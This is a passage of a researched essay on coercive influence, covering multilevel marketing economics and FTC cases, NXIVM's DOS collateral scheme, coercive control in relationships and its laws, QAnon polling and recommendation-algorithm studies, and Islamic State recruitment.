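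About a third of the students benefited, and the benefit was still apparent six months later. Another third showed no lasting effect, 19 percent dropped out partway, and 8 percent were harmed. Time's *Human Potential* also reports that 8 percent of students suffered psychological impairment, and gives a figure of 14 percent for those with a charismatic leader. The 14 percent figure is based on only a few people, since only about sixteen students in the whole sample were harmed.

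Kurzweil objected that students who attend for academic credit lack the motives of ordinary customers, who might be looking for a spouse or for sex. Commercial groups may have done more good than the Stanford groups because their members had come for reasons of their own. Or they may have done more harm, because paying customers may be more fragile than students and few commercial groups had leaders as skilled as Stanford's. Even with skilled leaders and weeks of meetings, most members of the Stanford groups were not measurably better off half a year later.

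Yalom later wrote in the chapter *Encounter Groups* that the movement was "dead and buried" but that other groups still widely used its techniques. Sales organizations are among the groups that use public testimony and applause the most.

### Why most of a sales network earns little

In multilevel marketing, a company sells its products through participants who receive no wage. They can resell the products at a profit and earn commissions on what their recruits buy, what those recruits' recruits buy, and so on down a network called the "downline". Participants who meet monthly sales and recruiting targets rise through ranks with names like Silver and Triple Diamond and earn better commissions.

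Suppose one founder recruits five people, each of them recruits five, and so on until the network has six levels. Everyone buys $100 of products a month, mostly for their own use, and earns $5 a month for each person anywhere below them.

| Level | People | Downline of each person | Monthly commission | After buying $100 of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3,905 | $19,525 | $19,425 |
| 2 | 5 | 780 | $3,900 | $3,800 |
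| 3 | 25 | 155 | $775 | $675 |
| 4 | 125 | 30 | $150 | $50 |
| 5 | 625 | 5 | $25 | −$75 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 0 | $0 | −$100 |

Of the 3,906 members, 3,750, or 96 percent, spend more than they receive. Everyone on the fifth level recruited five people, as the plan required, but still ends the month $75 down. If the network grows by two more levels, everyone now at the bottom will make money, but this takes 93,750 newcomers. They will all be losing money, so the share will still be 96 percent. Hard work can determine who gets the profitable positions, but it doesn't create more of them. Members can avoid losing out only if they sell a lot to people outside the network, or want the products enough that they would have bought them at that price anyway.

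Regulators have long made this argument. In a 1975 case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the cosmetics company Koscot had described a future with 400,000 "beauty advisors" earning over $8,000 a year each. For that to happen, Koscot would have needed annual retail sales of $8.6 billion, when all companies together sold $5.1 billion of such products.

In *Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosure Statements*, Hudson, Dickey and colleagues (2024), who were FTC staff, checked the websites of more than 600 multilevel marketing companies for statements of what participants earned. Only 79 companies had published one, and the staff analyzed 70 statements. From 27 of these, they could work out the share of participants who had received nothing from the company. It ranged from 3.6 to 90 percent and was more than half in 17 of the 27. They could estimate the share who received $1,000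 or less in a year for 33 companies, and at 32 of them it was more than half, often far more.

The statements made this hard to see. One listed average earnings for ten ranks, from $41.69 for the lowest, which included 92 percent of participants, to just over a million dollars for the highest. Most of the 70 statements left out at least some people who had earned little or nothing, and none subtracted all expenses.

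The law firm BakerHostetler's *FTC Releases Staff Report on Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosures* calls the staff report the latest in a series of attacks on the industry and points out that it is based only on a reading of the documents. Fourteen of the statements explicitly omit profits from reselling products, and companies that publish their figures may differ from those that don't. But the omitted retail profits would have to be very large to reverse the result. In a survey published in 2018 by the retirement organization AARP, nearly half of participants reported losing money.

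### Keeping up belief

The FTC's case against Amway, one of the oldest and largest companies in the industry, gives some idea why people go on paying for months under these conditions. The FTC and Washington State sued Amway and two affiliated training organizations in September 2026. According to *FTC Takes Decisive Action Against Amway* (2026), by the watchdog group Truth in Advertising, the median distributor received $139 in bonuses in 2023, before expenses. Fewer than 1,600 of more than 241,000 distributors received $40,000 or more, the yearly income the training groups had held out to recruits. The companies settled for $225 million, the most the FTC has ever obtained from a multilevel marketer, so no court has tested these allegations.

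According to the FTC, many recruits did not hear about Amway at first. The recruiter told them about a couple who had made enough money to stop working in their twenties or thirties and who might agree to mentor someone suitable. Prospects then tried to qualify, as they would for a good job, but almost anyone who followed instructions could join, and the mentor was usually an ordinary distributor. The training groups then told members to buy a set amount every month whether or not they could resell it, and to teach their own recruits to do the same. Distributors themselves bought more than three-quarters of the Amway products sold in the United States.

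*The good, the bad, and the ambivalent* (Pratt, 2000), an ethnography of Amway distributors, identifies two kinds of practice. "Sensebreaking" undermines the meaning people find in their present lives, and "sensegiving" supplies a new one. These resemble Schein's unfreezing and changing, but Amway used dissatisfaction where the Peking prison used hunger. When both practices succeeded, distributors identified with the organization. When either failed, they became ambivalent, drifted away or turned against it. Distributors who were not persuaded could leave, unlike the prisoners.

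Recruits also pay for the events and materials that persuade them. One former participant told the FTC about weekly meetings at $5 to $10, quarterly conferences at about $100 plus travel and a hotel, a subscription to the team's audio recordings, and self-help books. The conference speakers are people who succeeded. Amway's affiliates had 1,600 high earners, enough to put a different one on stage every night for four years, and the audience would have had no easy way of noticing the other 240,000 people who were not high earners.

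Recruiters also have members say the promise aloud. In April 2026 the FTC (2026) took action against a high-ranking recruiter who allegedly told newcomers they would earn "no less than six figures" and then had them repeat it to her. At another company she had promoted, 76.8 percent of active participants earned nothing in 2023. In its complaint, the FTC quotes her telling viewers that there was no difference between them and the families she had coached to become millionaires, and that it was "totally up to" them.

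That last sentence keeps distributors from treating their losses as evidence against the belief. If success depends only on effort, a bad month shows that the distributor needs to work harder, and someone who quits has failed personally and is no longer worth listening to. Of the 70 income statements that Hudson and colleagues read, 64 tied income to qualities such as hard work and diligence. None said plainly that there might be too many sellers or too little demand.

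### From courses to collateral

NXIVM, which Keith Raniere founded near Albany, New York, combined large-group training with multilevel marketing. It sold self-help workshops for thousands of dollars, and its members called Raniere "Vanguard". By most estimates, about 16,000 people took its courses. Perhaps 100 to 150 women later joined DOS, a secret society he created in 2015. *United States v. Raniere* (2022), the Second Circuit opinion upholding his sex trafficking convictions, presents the facts in the light most favorable to the prosecution, as is the rule in such appeals.

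DOS was a pyramid of "masters" and "slaves" with Raniere at the top, though recruits heard only that it was a society for women. Masters found most recruits in NXIVM's courses and looked for women who were having difficulties. To join, a woman had to prove her commitment by handing over "collateral", which could be sexually explicit pictures, rights to her money, or letters accusing relatives of crimes, whether or not the accusations were true.

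The actress Allison Mack recruited a woman the court calls Nicole. As collateral, Nicole wrote letters falsely accusing her father of sexual abuse and made an explicit video. Later she had to add credit card authorizations and the right to her grandmother's wedding ring. She did unpaid work for Mack, transcribing tapes and reviewing articles. Then Mack assigned her to contact Raniere and offer to do anything he asked, and he used this to subject her to sex acts. Nicole testified that she had "no choice", because she understood that breaking her commitment would mean the release of her collateral.

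DOS also branded its members with a symbol that, unknown to them, contained Raniere's initials. Each woman had to ask for the brand and call it an honor. On a recording played to jurors, Raniere suggested that she say this before the others held her down, so that it would not look like coercion. He was fabricating evidence of consent, and a researcher who saw only a video of the ceremony might have concluded that the women were converts.

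In 2019 a jury convicted Raniere on every count, including racketeering, sex trafficking and conspiracy to commit forced labor, and the judge later sentenced him to 120 years in prison. The jurors had to decide whether the threatened harm, which by law can include damage to a reputation, was serious enough to make a reasonable person in Nicole's position comply, not whether anyone had been brainwashed. The trial judge drew the same line when he decided who was owed restitution. Law&Crime reported that he counted a "slave" as a victim of the forced-labor conspiracy if she had done unpaid work for a master and her commitment was "secured by collateral".

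Nicole's testimony describes what Kelman called compliance. The courses may well have changed what some members believed, but Raniere evidently didn't rely on belief to keep the women obedient. Even the collateral did not always work. Another woman, Jay, had handed over a sex tape and added new material every month, but she refused and left when Mack told her to seduce Raniere.

### The defense, and where it fails

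A defender of these businesses could say that other businesses use the same techniques. Car dealerships hold pep talks and celebrate the salesman of the month. Law firms work their recruits past midnight. People who open restaurants are told that success takes dedication, although many restaurants close. The president of the sales networks' trade association said of the business, "You can make a lot of money, but most people don't." Many people also enjoyed the Forum, and many join a sales network only for the discount. The trade association said that 14.6 million people in the United States participated in 2022, and that 7.9 million of them only bought products for themselves.

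Much of this is right, and chanting is a poor basis for judging an organization. But an outsider can distinguish the cases by facts that can be checked without knowing what anyone is thinking. One is how far the sales pitch departs from the usual result. A recruit who hears the president's sentence before paying is in a different position from one who hears "no less than six figures". Another is who buys the product, since a company whose customers are mostly its own sellers can't enrich many of them. The most important is what happens to a person who says no. Someone who walks out of the Forum loses a few hundred dollars. A distributor who quits loses what she has spent and perhaps some friends, and the Unification Church imposed similar losses on people who left. If Nicole said no, her master could choose to do her new harm.

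### Leaving and getting the money back

Most people who join multilevel marketing companies leave. One company boasted of a retention rate more than triple the industry average of 15 to 20 percent. Hudson and colleagues reproduce another company's figures, in which participants with no earnings had been in the business for about five months and those earning over $200,000 for more than eight years. This attrition is at least as high as Barker found among people who joined the Unification Church, and it suggests that the meetings and recordings seldom hold people for long once the losses are clear.

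The industry also points out that few people claim refunds. Truth in Advertising's *The FTC Is Not Anti Direct Selling* replies that the issue is whether misleading claims led people to buy, regardless of how many later asked for their money back. The refund terms can also be narrow. One company would refund 90 percent of later orders, but only if the person resigned within a year and still had the products unopened. Someone who has come to believe that quitting is failure may put off resigning until the year is over.

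Government cases recover some of the rest. Nearly all of Amway's $225 million is meant for consumers. Customers of IM Mastery Academy fared worse. The company sold training in currency trading through a recruiting network and, according to the FTC, took in more than $1.2 billion from 2018 on. Its owners gave up $90 million in assets, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Targets MLM Trading Scheme With $90 Million Asset Surrender*, or less than eight cents for every dollar the company had collected.

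The court ordered Raniere to pay nearly $3.5 million to the women of DOS. Courthouse News reported that the money was to cover medical and mental health treatment and the removal of the brands.

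## Coercive control in intimate relationships

Coercive control is a pattern of isolation, surveillance, regulation and intimidation by which one partner dominates another, with or without violence. A controlling partner can punish someone for saying no, as Nicole's master in DOS could, but without an organization's help. The American sociologist Evan Stark, who had helped found an early shelter for battered women, made the term widely known with his book *Coercive Control* (2007).

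### A crime against liberty

Stark objected that police and courts looked at abuse one assault at a time. Stark and Hester (2019), in a review also called *Coercive Control*, describe research in Northumberland, England, where more than 96 percent of police calls about domestic abuse ended without a conviction or punishment. Officers treated each call as a new matter, so a man's fiftieth offense was no more likely to lead to punishment than his first.

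Many women described abuse that was continuous. Stark distinguished coercion, the use of force or threats to get a particular response, from control, which secures obedience indirectly by taking away what a person needs to refuse. A man who isolates his partner removes the people who might tell her that his behavior is not normal. If he also takes her wages, she cannot pay for a room elsewhere. He may set rules for how she dresses, speaks, works and has sex, and check that she follows them. Some men in Stark's cases made women keep logs of what they ate, or played "beeper games" with a pager. Constant belittling makes it harder for her to trust her sense that something is wrong.

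Most of these acts look minor in isolation. *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself*, a paper on the trauma that coercive control causes, gives the example of someone who regularly takes a partner's car just before she needs it for work. This would be inconsiderate even once, but if it happens every week she may lose her job.

Stark called coercive control a "liberty crime". Kidnapping is a serious crime even if the hostage comes home uninjured, because the hostage was not free to leave. In Stark's view, a woman who needs permission to phone her sister has lost the same kind of freedom, and counting her injuries does not measure that loss.

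He also thought that men's control of women depended on inequality between the sexes. People already expect women to cook and clean, so a husband's rules about housework may not seem strange. But a British survey of 746 lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people found coercive control in same-sex relationships too, so a partner can evidently get this kind of power in other ways.

### Luke, Sophia and Maggie

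*Rise in coercive control charges marks a decade of progress*, published by England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), includes the accounts of two women abused by the same man, Luke. The CPS changed all three names. Luke had been convicted of controlling or coercive behavior, rape and other offenses.

Sophia was young and going through a bad time when she met her partner. He sent her many comforting texts every day. He then cut her off from her family and objected when she spoke to old male friends. After all his support, she felt guilty about speaking to them, "like I'd done something wrong". He told her how to look and mocked her in front of his friends, but he was charming in public, which made it hard for her to confide in anyone. He began turning up wherever she went. When she tried to leave him, he threatened to kill himself.

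Maggie's relationship also began with intense affection. Within months Luke was going through her phone, blocking her friends and telling her what to wear. At first she thought he was looking out for her. Later he assaulted her physically and sexually, and she went to the police after a violent incident. It was only then that she slowly began to see the earlier rules as part of the same abuse.

The CPS chose this case to publicize its work, so it is probably clearer than most. The case is useful because two women described the same sequence of affection, isolation, rules and violence.

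### One captor and a front door

The idea has roots in research on captivity. According to *Women are safe only when they are free and equal*, an article about Stark's work, earlier writers had used the term "coercive control" for the treatment of hostages and prisoners of war. Women's shelters had also adopted Biderman's chart, a 1950s list of the methods Chinese captors used on American airmen, because residents recognized those methods from their own homes. The psychiatrist Judith Herman argued in the 1990s that domination has similar psychological effects in a political prison and in a marriage.

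Schein thought the group cell changed people because several cellmates agreed with each other. Luke was only one person, but he had driven away most of the people who might have disagreed with him, and those who saw only his charm had no reason to contradict him. He also had an advantage over Vincent's interrogators because both women had trusted him before he began to control them. A partner knows from years of ordinary intimacy what a woman is ashamed of and whom she would protect, and can tailor the rules to her.

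The most obvious difference is that the victim can usually leave the house. She goes to work and buys groceries, and neighbors reasonably wonder why she comes back. Part of the reason is that she may lose her home, her income and daily contact with her children if she leaves for good. She may also expect her partner to follow her, in which case leaving would not free her.

### Whether control works without violence

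If coercive control works without violence, it is a much closer precedent for influence by software than thought reform in Chinese prisons is. Surveys find relationships with coercive control but no violence, though these seem to be a minority of abusive relationships. In a national American survey that Stark and Hester cite, 3 percent of women reported a high level of control and no violence. Stark and Hester estimate that women become trapped without any notable violent incident in perhaps as many as a third of coercive control cases.

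They also describe a study of 965 separated couples in Arizona whom a court had ordered into mediation. A quarter of the women said their husbands had used coercive control "a lot" or "all the time" in the past year, while 10 percent reported moderate or high physical abuse. Control during the marriage predicted women's fear and distress after separation far better than physical violence did. Of the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after separating, 80 percent had experienced moderate to high control but little or no physical violence during the marriage.

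*He could scare me without laying a hand on me* (Crossman, Hardesty and Raffaelli, 2016) compared eight divorcing mothers who had lived under nonviolent control with 47 others, some of whom had experienced violent control and some neither violence nor control. Stark and Hester conclude from this study that the consequences of control appear similar with and without violence, but eight women is a small sample for that conclusion.

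There is much more evidence on mental health. *The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control* (Lohmann, Cowlishaw and colleagues, 2023) pooled the results of 45 studies. Coercive control had a correlation of 0.32 with post-traumatic stress and 0.27 with depression, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For physical violence, earlier reviews had found correlations of 0.34 with post-traumatic stress and between 0.25 and 0.35 with depression. Coercive control therefore seems to be about as strongly associated with distress as physical violence is. But these correlations were not adjusted for other factors, and many of the women had experienced both. *Domestic Coercive Control and Common Mental Disorders among Women in Informal Settlements*, a survey of more than 4,000 women in Mumbai, found that control was independently associated with double the odds of depression,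 anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Even this result does not rule out the possibility that distressed women are easier to control.

A skeptic would say that the threat of violence usually enforces the rules, even when no one has been violent recently. *Predictors of spousal coercive control and its association with intimate partner violence* supports this with data from a national survey in India. The predicted share of women who had suffered physical violence in the past year rose from 13 percent among those who reported no controlling acts to 53 percent among those who reported six. The other 47 percent of women who reported six acts were predicted to have suffered no physical violence that year, but some of them may have been hit earlier or had good reason to expect violence.

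In a Finnish survey, older women whose partners had not assaulted them for an average of ten years reported more fear and depression than younger women whose partners were still violent. Stark and Hester take this as evidence that control can cause harm long after violence ends. But the older women had been assaulted in the past, and that earlier violence may have been enough to keep them afraid. The survey fits both explanations. The studies show that a man can keep his partner afraid and obedient for years without continuing to hit her, but they are much weaker evidence that he could do so if she had never had any reason to fear him.

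### Making it a crime

Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act made controlling or coercive behavior an offense in England and Wales in December 2015, with a maximum sentence of five years. In 2018, the Scottish Parliament unanimously passed a broader law that puts physical, sexual, psychological and financial abuse into a single offense and allows longer sentences. New South Wales was the first Australian state to pass such a law. Western Australia has promised its own for 2027, according to OUTinPerth's *Coercive control legislation promised in 2027* (2026).

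| | England and Wales | Scotland | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | December 2015 | April 2019 | July 2024 |
| Who can be a victim | Partners, former partners and relatives | Partners and former partners | Partners and former partners |
| Effect on the victim | She feared violence at least twice, or suffered serious alarm or distress that disrupted her daily life | A reasonable person would expect the behavior to harm her | A reasonable person would expect it to make her fear violence or seriously disrupt her daily life |
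| The offender's state of mind | He knew or should have known the effect | He intended harm or was reckless about it | He intended to coerce or control her |

The English offense originally left out former partners who lived apart, but Parliament later added them. The offense still depends on what the victim felt, so she usually has to describe it in court. In Scotland, by contrast, prosecutors do not have to prove that she was harmed.

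Police in England and Wales recorded 9,053 coercive control offenses in the year to March 2018 and 17,616 a year later. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) said that better recognition by the police could explain the rise (quoted in Jacques, 2019, *Coercive control offences have almost doubled in the past year*). By the year to March 2025 the number had reached 49,557, according to the charity Women's Aid (quoted in QOSHE, 2026, *Legal Expert Shares 4 Subtle Signs Of Coercive Control*). Nobody knows whether the behavior itself has become more common, because the national crime survey has no single measure of it. The survey's questions cannot capture everything in the legal definition (ONS, 2025).

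Most recorded offenses do not lead to a charge, although the CPS counted 4,955 charges in 2024, up from 198 in 2016. Glastonbury Nub News reported that about 6 percent of the offenses recorded in the year to March 2023 led to a charge, and that courts convicted between 52 and 60 percent of those charged. These rates imply three or four convictions per hundred recorded offenses, though some of the other men may have been convicted of assault instead.

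New South Wales has had even fewer results. The *Coercive control monitoring report* (2026), from the state crime statistics bureau BOCSAR, lists 473 recorded incidents and 22 charges in the law's first eighteen months. By the end of 2025, one charge had been proven, prosecutors had withdrawn four, and 17 were still before the courts. Police laid other charges, most often for intimidation or assault, in 186 of the cases where they did not charge coercive control. Advocates quoted in SBS's *Why landmark coercive control laws have only led to a handful of charges* blame the low number of charges on an "incredibly high" legal threshold.

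Prosecutors prefer to charge assault, which is easier to prove. An assault happens at one moment, and a photograph can show the injury. To prove coercive control, they have to gather evidence of small acts over months and persuade a jury that the acts form a pattern. Victims may not see the pattern, and officers who arrive after a fight may not ask about it. The British Home Office's *Review of the controlling or coercive behaviour offence* found that only a small part of this behavior comes to police attention or is recorded as coercive control.

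Some prosecutions also fail because the victim withdraws. ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026), which covers all domestic abuse prosecutions, reports that 73.1 percent ended in conviction in the year to March 2026. Of the 16,416 that failed, 7,599 failed for reasons connected with the victim, such as retracting a statement or not coming to court. Prosecutors can go ahead without the victim, but this is harder when the crime consists largely of what she went through at home.

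### Phones, trackers and smart homes

Harassment, monitoring or tracking was the most common behavior in the New South Wales records, appearing in 56 percent of incidents, compared with 30 percent for physical violence. A man could use a pager only to tell his partner that he wanted an answer, but through her phone he can see where she is and whom she has written to. A tracker hidden in her car works even if she leaves the phone at home. Someone who set up a couple's doorbell camera, locks or thermostat may still control the devices after moving out.

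These devices make monitoring easier. A jealous husband once had to follow his wife or question her every evening, which took time and was visible to her. Now she may not know when he is watching, so she has to behave as if he always is. Monitoring can also look like affection at first. Jennifer Hardesty, one of the researchers on the study of divorcing mothers, said in an interview published by the University of Illinois that constant texts may seem to show interest, and that survivors often recognize them as control only in hindsight.

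Police expect AI to add to this. NCVPP's *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026), a national assessment for police in England and Wales, lists AI among the developments creating new risks for victims and complicating investigations. It also predicts more abuse through technology. These broad judgments do not show how many controlling partners use AI or how much difference it makes to them.

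### Leaving, and what remains

Leaving a controlling partner usually takes several attempts over a long period. Women weigh the danger of staying against the danger of leaving, and their decision can change when money runs out or the partner threatens the children. Going back may therefore be a reasonable choice between bad options, and it does not show that a woman has come to share her partner's view of her.

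Many men continue the abuse after separation. In one British study that Stark and Hester quote, more than 90 percent of women experienced this. Some of the divorcing mothers in the American research still felt imprisoned, although they had lived apart from their husbands for eight months on average. Sophia moved far away and Luke is in prison, but she still has panic attacks at night and checks over her shoulder. Maggie said that the prosecution helped her start to heal, but that she was still learning to trust her instincts. Lohmann and colleagues note a lack of tested psychological programs for long-term recovery, since most existing help deals with immediate safety.

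Most of the evidence on how victims change concerns their conduct. One English victim deliberately complied with the man who abused her daily. She stopped wearing makeup, doing her hair and seeing health services "to prevent further paranoia and jealousy" on his part. Control can also push women into acts they might never have chosen. The Sentencing Academy's *Coercive Control as Mitigation at Sentencing* cites Prison Reform Trust research finding that control by a male partner or relative leads many women to commit crimes.

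Sophia's guilt about her male friends went beyond compliance. For a time she accepted Luke's rule as a moral standard, apparently because he had been kind to her. Kelman would have called this identification, and it faded after the relationship ended. Both women also lost confidence in their own perceptions, and this lasted longer. Sophia thought she was being "overly dramatic" until she read the list of charges.

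Like the camp staff in Korea, a controlling partner can get a great deal of obedience from a woman without changing her values, and may not care whether she agrees with him. But most women who describe these relationships to researchers and prosecutors have come to see them as abuse. A woman who had fully adopted her partner's values would be unlikely to call the police or volunteer for a study, so we don't know how many such women there are.

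## QAnon and online radicalization

Luke controlled women he knew intimately, but whoever wrote the messages behind QAnon probably never met most of the people who believed them. QAnon began on October 28, 2017, when an anonymous user of the message board 4chan claimed to have a high security clearance and inside knowledge of the Trump administration. Followers called this person Q, and nobody has proved who wrote Q's messages. Followers came to believe that Satan-worshipping child traffickers ran the government, and that Donald Trump was secretly preparing to arrest them in what they called "the Storm". The movement had no premises, membership list or visible leader, and followers could leave by no longer reading about it online.

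### How followers persuaded each other

By December 2020, Q had posted nearly 5,000 short messages, or "drops". Many consisted of questions and vague references to famous people, so readers had to work out what they meant. *The Gospel According to Q* (2021) describes followers who devoted themselves to decoding the drops and supporters who built and paid for websites that collected them. *No Calm in The Storm* (2021) counts 29 such archives, 196 sites for QAnon news and "research", and 23 that sold merchandise or otherwise profited from the theory.

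In November 2017 Trump sipped water from a bottle, and followers took this as a secret sign that the mass arrests were about to begin. QAnon followers came up with many of these interpretations on their own, whereas Vincent got his arguments from his cellmates. People tend to trust conclusions they believe they reached themselves. Clever interpretations also won praise from strangers, and the best-known interpreters became minor celebrities. One couple started a livestream about QAnon and used it to ask for donations.

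Followers could easily find matches between Trump's posts and Q's drops because there were so many pairs to compare. Suppose Trump posted 30 messages a day and followers checked each one against 5,000 drops, for a total of 150,000 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 matched by chance, followers would find 15 apparent confirmations every day.

The theory also appealed to values people already had, which Kelman thought was necessary for internalized change. Religion News Service reports that many followers, particularly women, came to QAnon through appeals to protect children. Fear of child sex trafficking predated QAnon. Uscinski and Enders (2021), in *Unfounded fears about sex trafficking did not begin with QAnon*, found that most Americans disliked QAnon but greatly overestimated the extent of child sex trafficking.

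Q's first message said that Hillary Clinton was about to be arrested. Q also said that disinformation was necessary, so when such predictions failed, followers could conclude that Q had been misleading the enemy. When Trump left office in January 2021 without any of the predicted arrests, some followers gave up, while others picked new dates.

Q had stopped posting the month before. VICE reported that six messages purportedly from Q appeared in June 2022 and three more that fall. It also reported that someone had altered the user IDs on the first two, which only the site's administrators could do. By then followers had invented theories of their own or joined splinter groups. They had always written most of QAnon themselves, so they could continue without Q. Spiralism, a later movement among chatbot users, also grew around cryptic text.

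### How many people believed it

Polls from fall 2020 produced different estimates of how many Americans supported QAnon. Mother Jones' *How big a deal is QAnon anyway* (2020) compares two polls from the same two weeks of September, in which 3 and 9.4 percent of respondents answered positively. Defense One (2021) describes a third poll from that month in which 56 percent of Republicans, or about 14 percent of the country, "believed" QAnon.

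QAnon's favorability in a poll depends on whether the percentage is taken from all respondents or only those who have heard of it. In ISD's *QAnon and conspiracy beliefs full toplines* (2020), about 60 percent of respondents had heard nothing about QAnon. Among those who had heard of it, 18 percent had a favorable impression, or 7 percent of the whole sample.

The longest series comes from PRRI, an American polling organization. Its *QAnon Beliefs and Believers* classifies people by whether they agree with three statements, none of which mentions Q. The first is that Satan-worshipping pedophiles who run a global child sex trafficking operation control the government, the media and finance. The second is that a coming storm will sweep away the elites and restore the rightful leaders. The third is that true patriots may have to use violence to save the country.

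| Date | What the pollster asked about | Positive answers, all adults |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Whether feelings toward QAnon were positive (NBC News) | 3 percent |
| September 2020 | Whether QAnon was good for the country (Pew) | 9.4 percent |
| Fall 2020 | Whether the respondent's impression of QAnon was favorable (ISD) | 7 percent |
| October 2020 | "I am a believer in QAnon" | 7 percent |
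| March 2021 | PRRI's three statements | 14 percent |
| March 2022 | PRRI's three statements | 18 percent |
| 2023 | PRRI's three statements | 23 percent |
| 2024 | PRRI's three statements | 19 percent |

The October 2020 figure comes from *Who Supports QAnon*, by Enders, Uscinski and colleagues, who also asked people in six polls to rate the movement from 0 to 100. The national average was 21 in August 2019 and 16 in October 2020, with no sign of growth between them. Floridians rated QAnon two points above Fidel Castro. The later PRRI figures come from PRRI's *How Widespread Are QAnon Beliefs* and *Christian Nationalism Across All 50 States* (a survey of 22,260 adults), and from a summary by the secularist group FFRF. Because the questions changed, the jump from 7 to 14 percent in the table does not mean that support doubled over the winter.

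Agreeing with PRRI's statements is weak evidence that QAnon had converted anyone, because someone could expect a political "storm" without having heard of Q. Answers also depend on who holds power. In PRRI's *Political Violence in America*, the share of Republicans who agreed with the statement about violence fell from 35 percent in August 2021, under Joe Biden, to 19 percent in December 2025, under Trump. Among Democrats, it rose in late 2025 to 17 percent, the highest yet. A deep change of values would be unlikely to follow elections so closely.

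Some survey respondents tend to say yes whatever the question. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* discusses experiments in which the political scientists Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts randomly gave people opposite versions of the same question. They found that this tendency can inflate estimates of some conspiracy beliefs by half or more. Inattentive respondents and "survey trolls" also cause errors. People may also hide beliefs that embarrass them. List experiments, in which respondents reveal only how many statements in a list they accept, suggest that ordinary questions overstate support for QAnon about twofold. But a similar experiment in seven countries found that people underreported their conspiracy beliefs.

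Very few QAnon believers committed crimes. One who did, Matthew Wright, used an armored truck to block a bridge near the Hoover Dam in June 2018 and demanded a government report that followers thought officials were hiding. By late 2021, researchers at the University of Maryland had identified about a hundred followers who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States, more than half of them at the Capitol on January 6. If 7 percent of adults were believers, that is fewer than one believer in 100,000. The count surely missed some people, but even ten times as many would be fewer than one in 10,000.

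### Whether algorithms radicalize

Some of the best evidence against recommendation algorithms came from Facebook's own staff. According to an internal presentation in 2016, the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups. In 2019 a Facebook researcher set up an account for "Carol Smith", an invented conservative mother in North Carolina, and within two days the site was recommending QAnon groups to her. These findings show that the algorithms recommended QAnon to people who had not searched for it, but not how a real user like Carol would have responded.

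Audits of YouTube also rely on invented users. For *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), researchers trained about 100,000 automated accounts by having them watch videos with a particular political slant. They then recorded YouTube's homepage recommendations and the videos that played if an account kept following the "up next" suggestions. The recommendations leaned toward each account's politics, especially for right-leaning accounts, and became more radical the further an account followed the suggestions.

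*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Watts, 2023) used bots to estimate what real viewers would have watched if they had let YouTube choose. Some bots copied real users' viewing, while others followed recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that relied only on recommendations watched less partisan material than those that copied users, and the difference was largest for heavy partisan viewers.

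The two results are compatible. Suppose 80 percent of the videos a viewer chooses are partisan, compared with 50 percent of those YouTube recommends based on his viewing history. An audit would correctly find that the recommendations favor his side, yet he would see less partisan material by following them than by choosing for himself. Both studies came after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so neither shows what YouTube recommended when QAnon was new.

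Chen, Nyhan and colleagues followed the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, and they usually arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites. These viewers seem to have wanted such content before they found it, though videos watched years earlier could have contributed to the resentment measured in 2020.

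Bots can't be persuaded, so testing persuasion requires experiments on people. The largest took place around the 2020 election, when academics worked with Meta to study Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, and Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using the platforms. Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site resembling YouTube and skewed its recommendations. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in X feeds, and Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed.

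| Experiment | Participants | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess: chronological feed | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Three months | No measurable change in polarization |
| Nyhan: a third fewer like-minded posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Three months | No measurable change on eight attitude measures |
| Allcott: account switched off | About 20,000 on Facebook and 16,000 on Instagram | Six weeks | Little or no change in polarization |
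| Liu: skewed video recommendations | Nearly 9,000 | One sitting | Small or no change in policy views |
| Piccardi: more or fewer hostile posts | 1,256 on X | Ten days | Feelings toward the other party moved about 2 points out of 100 |
| Gauthier: algorithm on or off | 4,965 on X | Seven weeks | Turning it on moved some political views to the right; turning it off did not move them back |

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the result was lopsided because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. If Facebook's algorithm worked the same way, that would explain why Guess and colleagues found little effect from removing it after it had shaped people's feeds for years. Critics also point out that Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so the ordinary feed in Guess and colleagues' experiments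 was not typical.

The experiments are good evidence that seeing a different feed for a few weeks does not greatly change the average user's politics, but they are much weaker evidence about rare conversions. If Facebook's feed had turned one user in 1,000 into an extremist, a sample of 23,000 would contain about 23 of them, too few to noticeably change any average. Researchers could detect such conversions with random assignment only if they had far larger samples or a way to find the users at greatest risk.

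Enders and colleagues found that support for QAnon correlated with antisocial personality traits (0.41) and with a general tendency to see conspiracies. Such people may have been looking for something like QAnon, and recommendations probably helped them find it. Reddit banned QAnon groups in 2018, and Twitter, Facebook and YouTube did so in 2020. *The Gospel According to Q* reports that the banned communities reappeared on smaller sites. The most committed followers were willing to move, but casual readers may not have looked for another page.

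### Recruiters and chatbots in private conversation

The Islamic State combined public propaganda with one-on-one recruitment. In 2015, the terrorism researcher J. M. Berger described how this recruitment usually worked. Supporters watched social media for curious newcomers, surrounded them with attention and encouraged them to drop other friends. They then moved the promising ones to private messages, where they suggested traveling to Syria or carrying out an attack.

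That year The New York Times profiled "Alex", a lonely 23-year-old who taught Sunday school in rural Washington State. She had gone online to find out why anyone would support the group. Its sympathizers answered her questions politely, and a man in Britain began talking with her for hours almost every day. He sent her books and chocolate and advised her against visiting a nearby mosque. She secretly converted to Islam. The kindness resembled the Unification Church's love bombing, except that her family in the next room could not see it.

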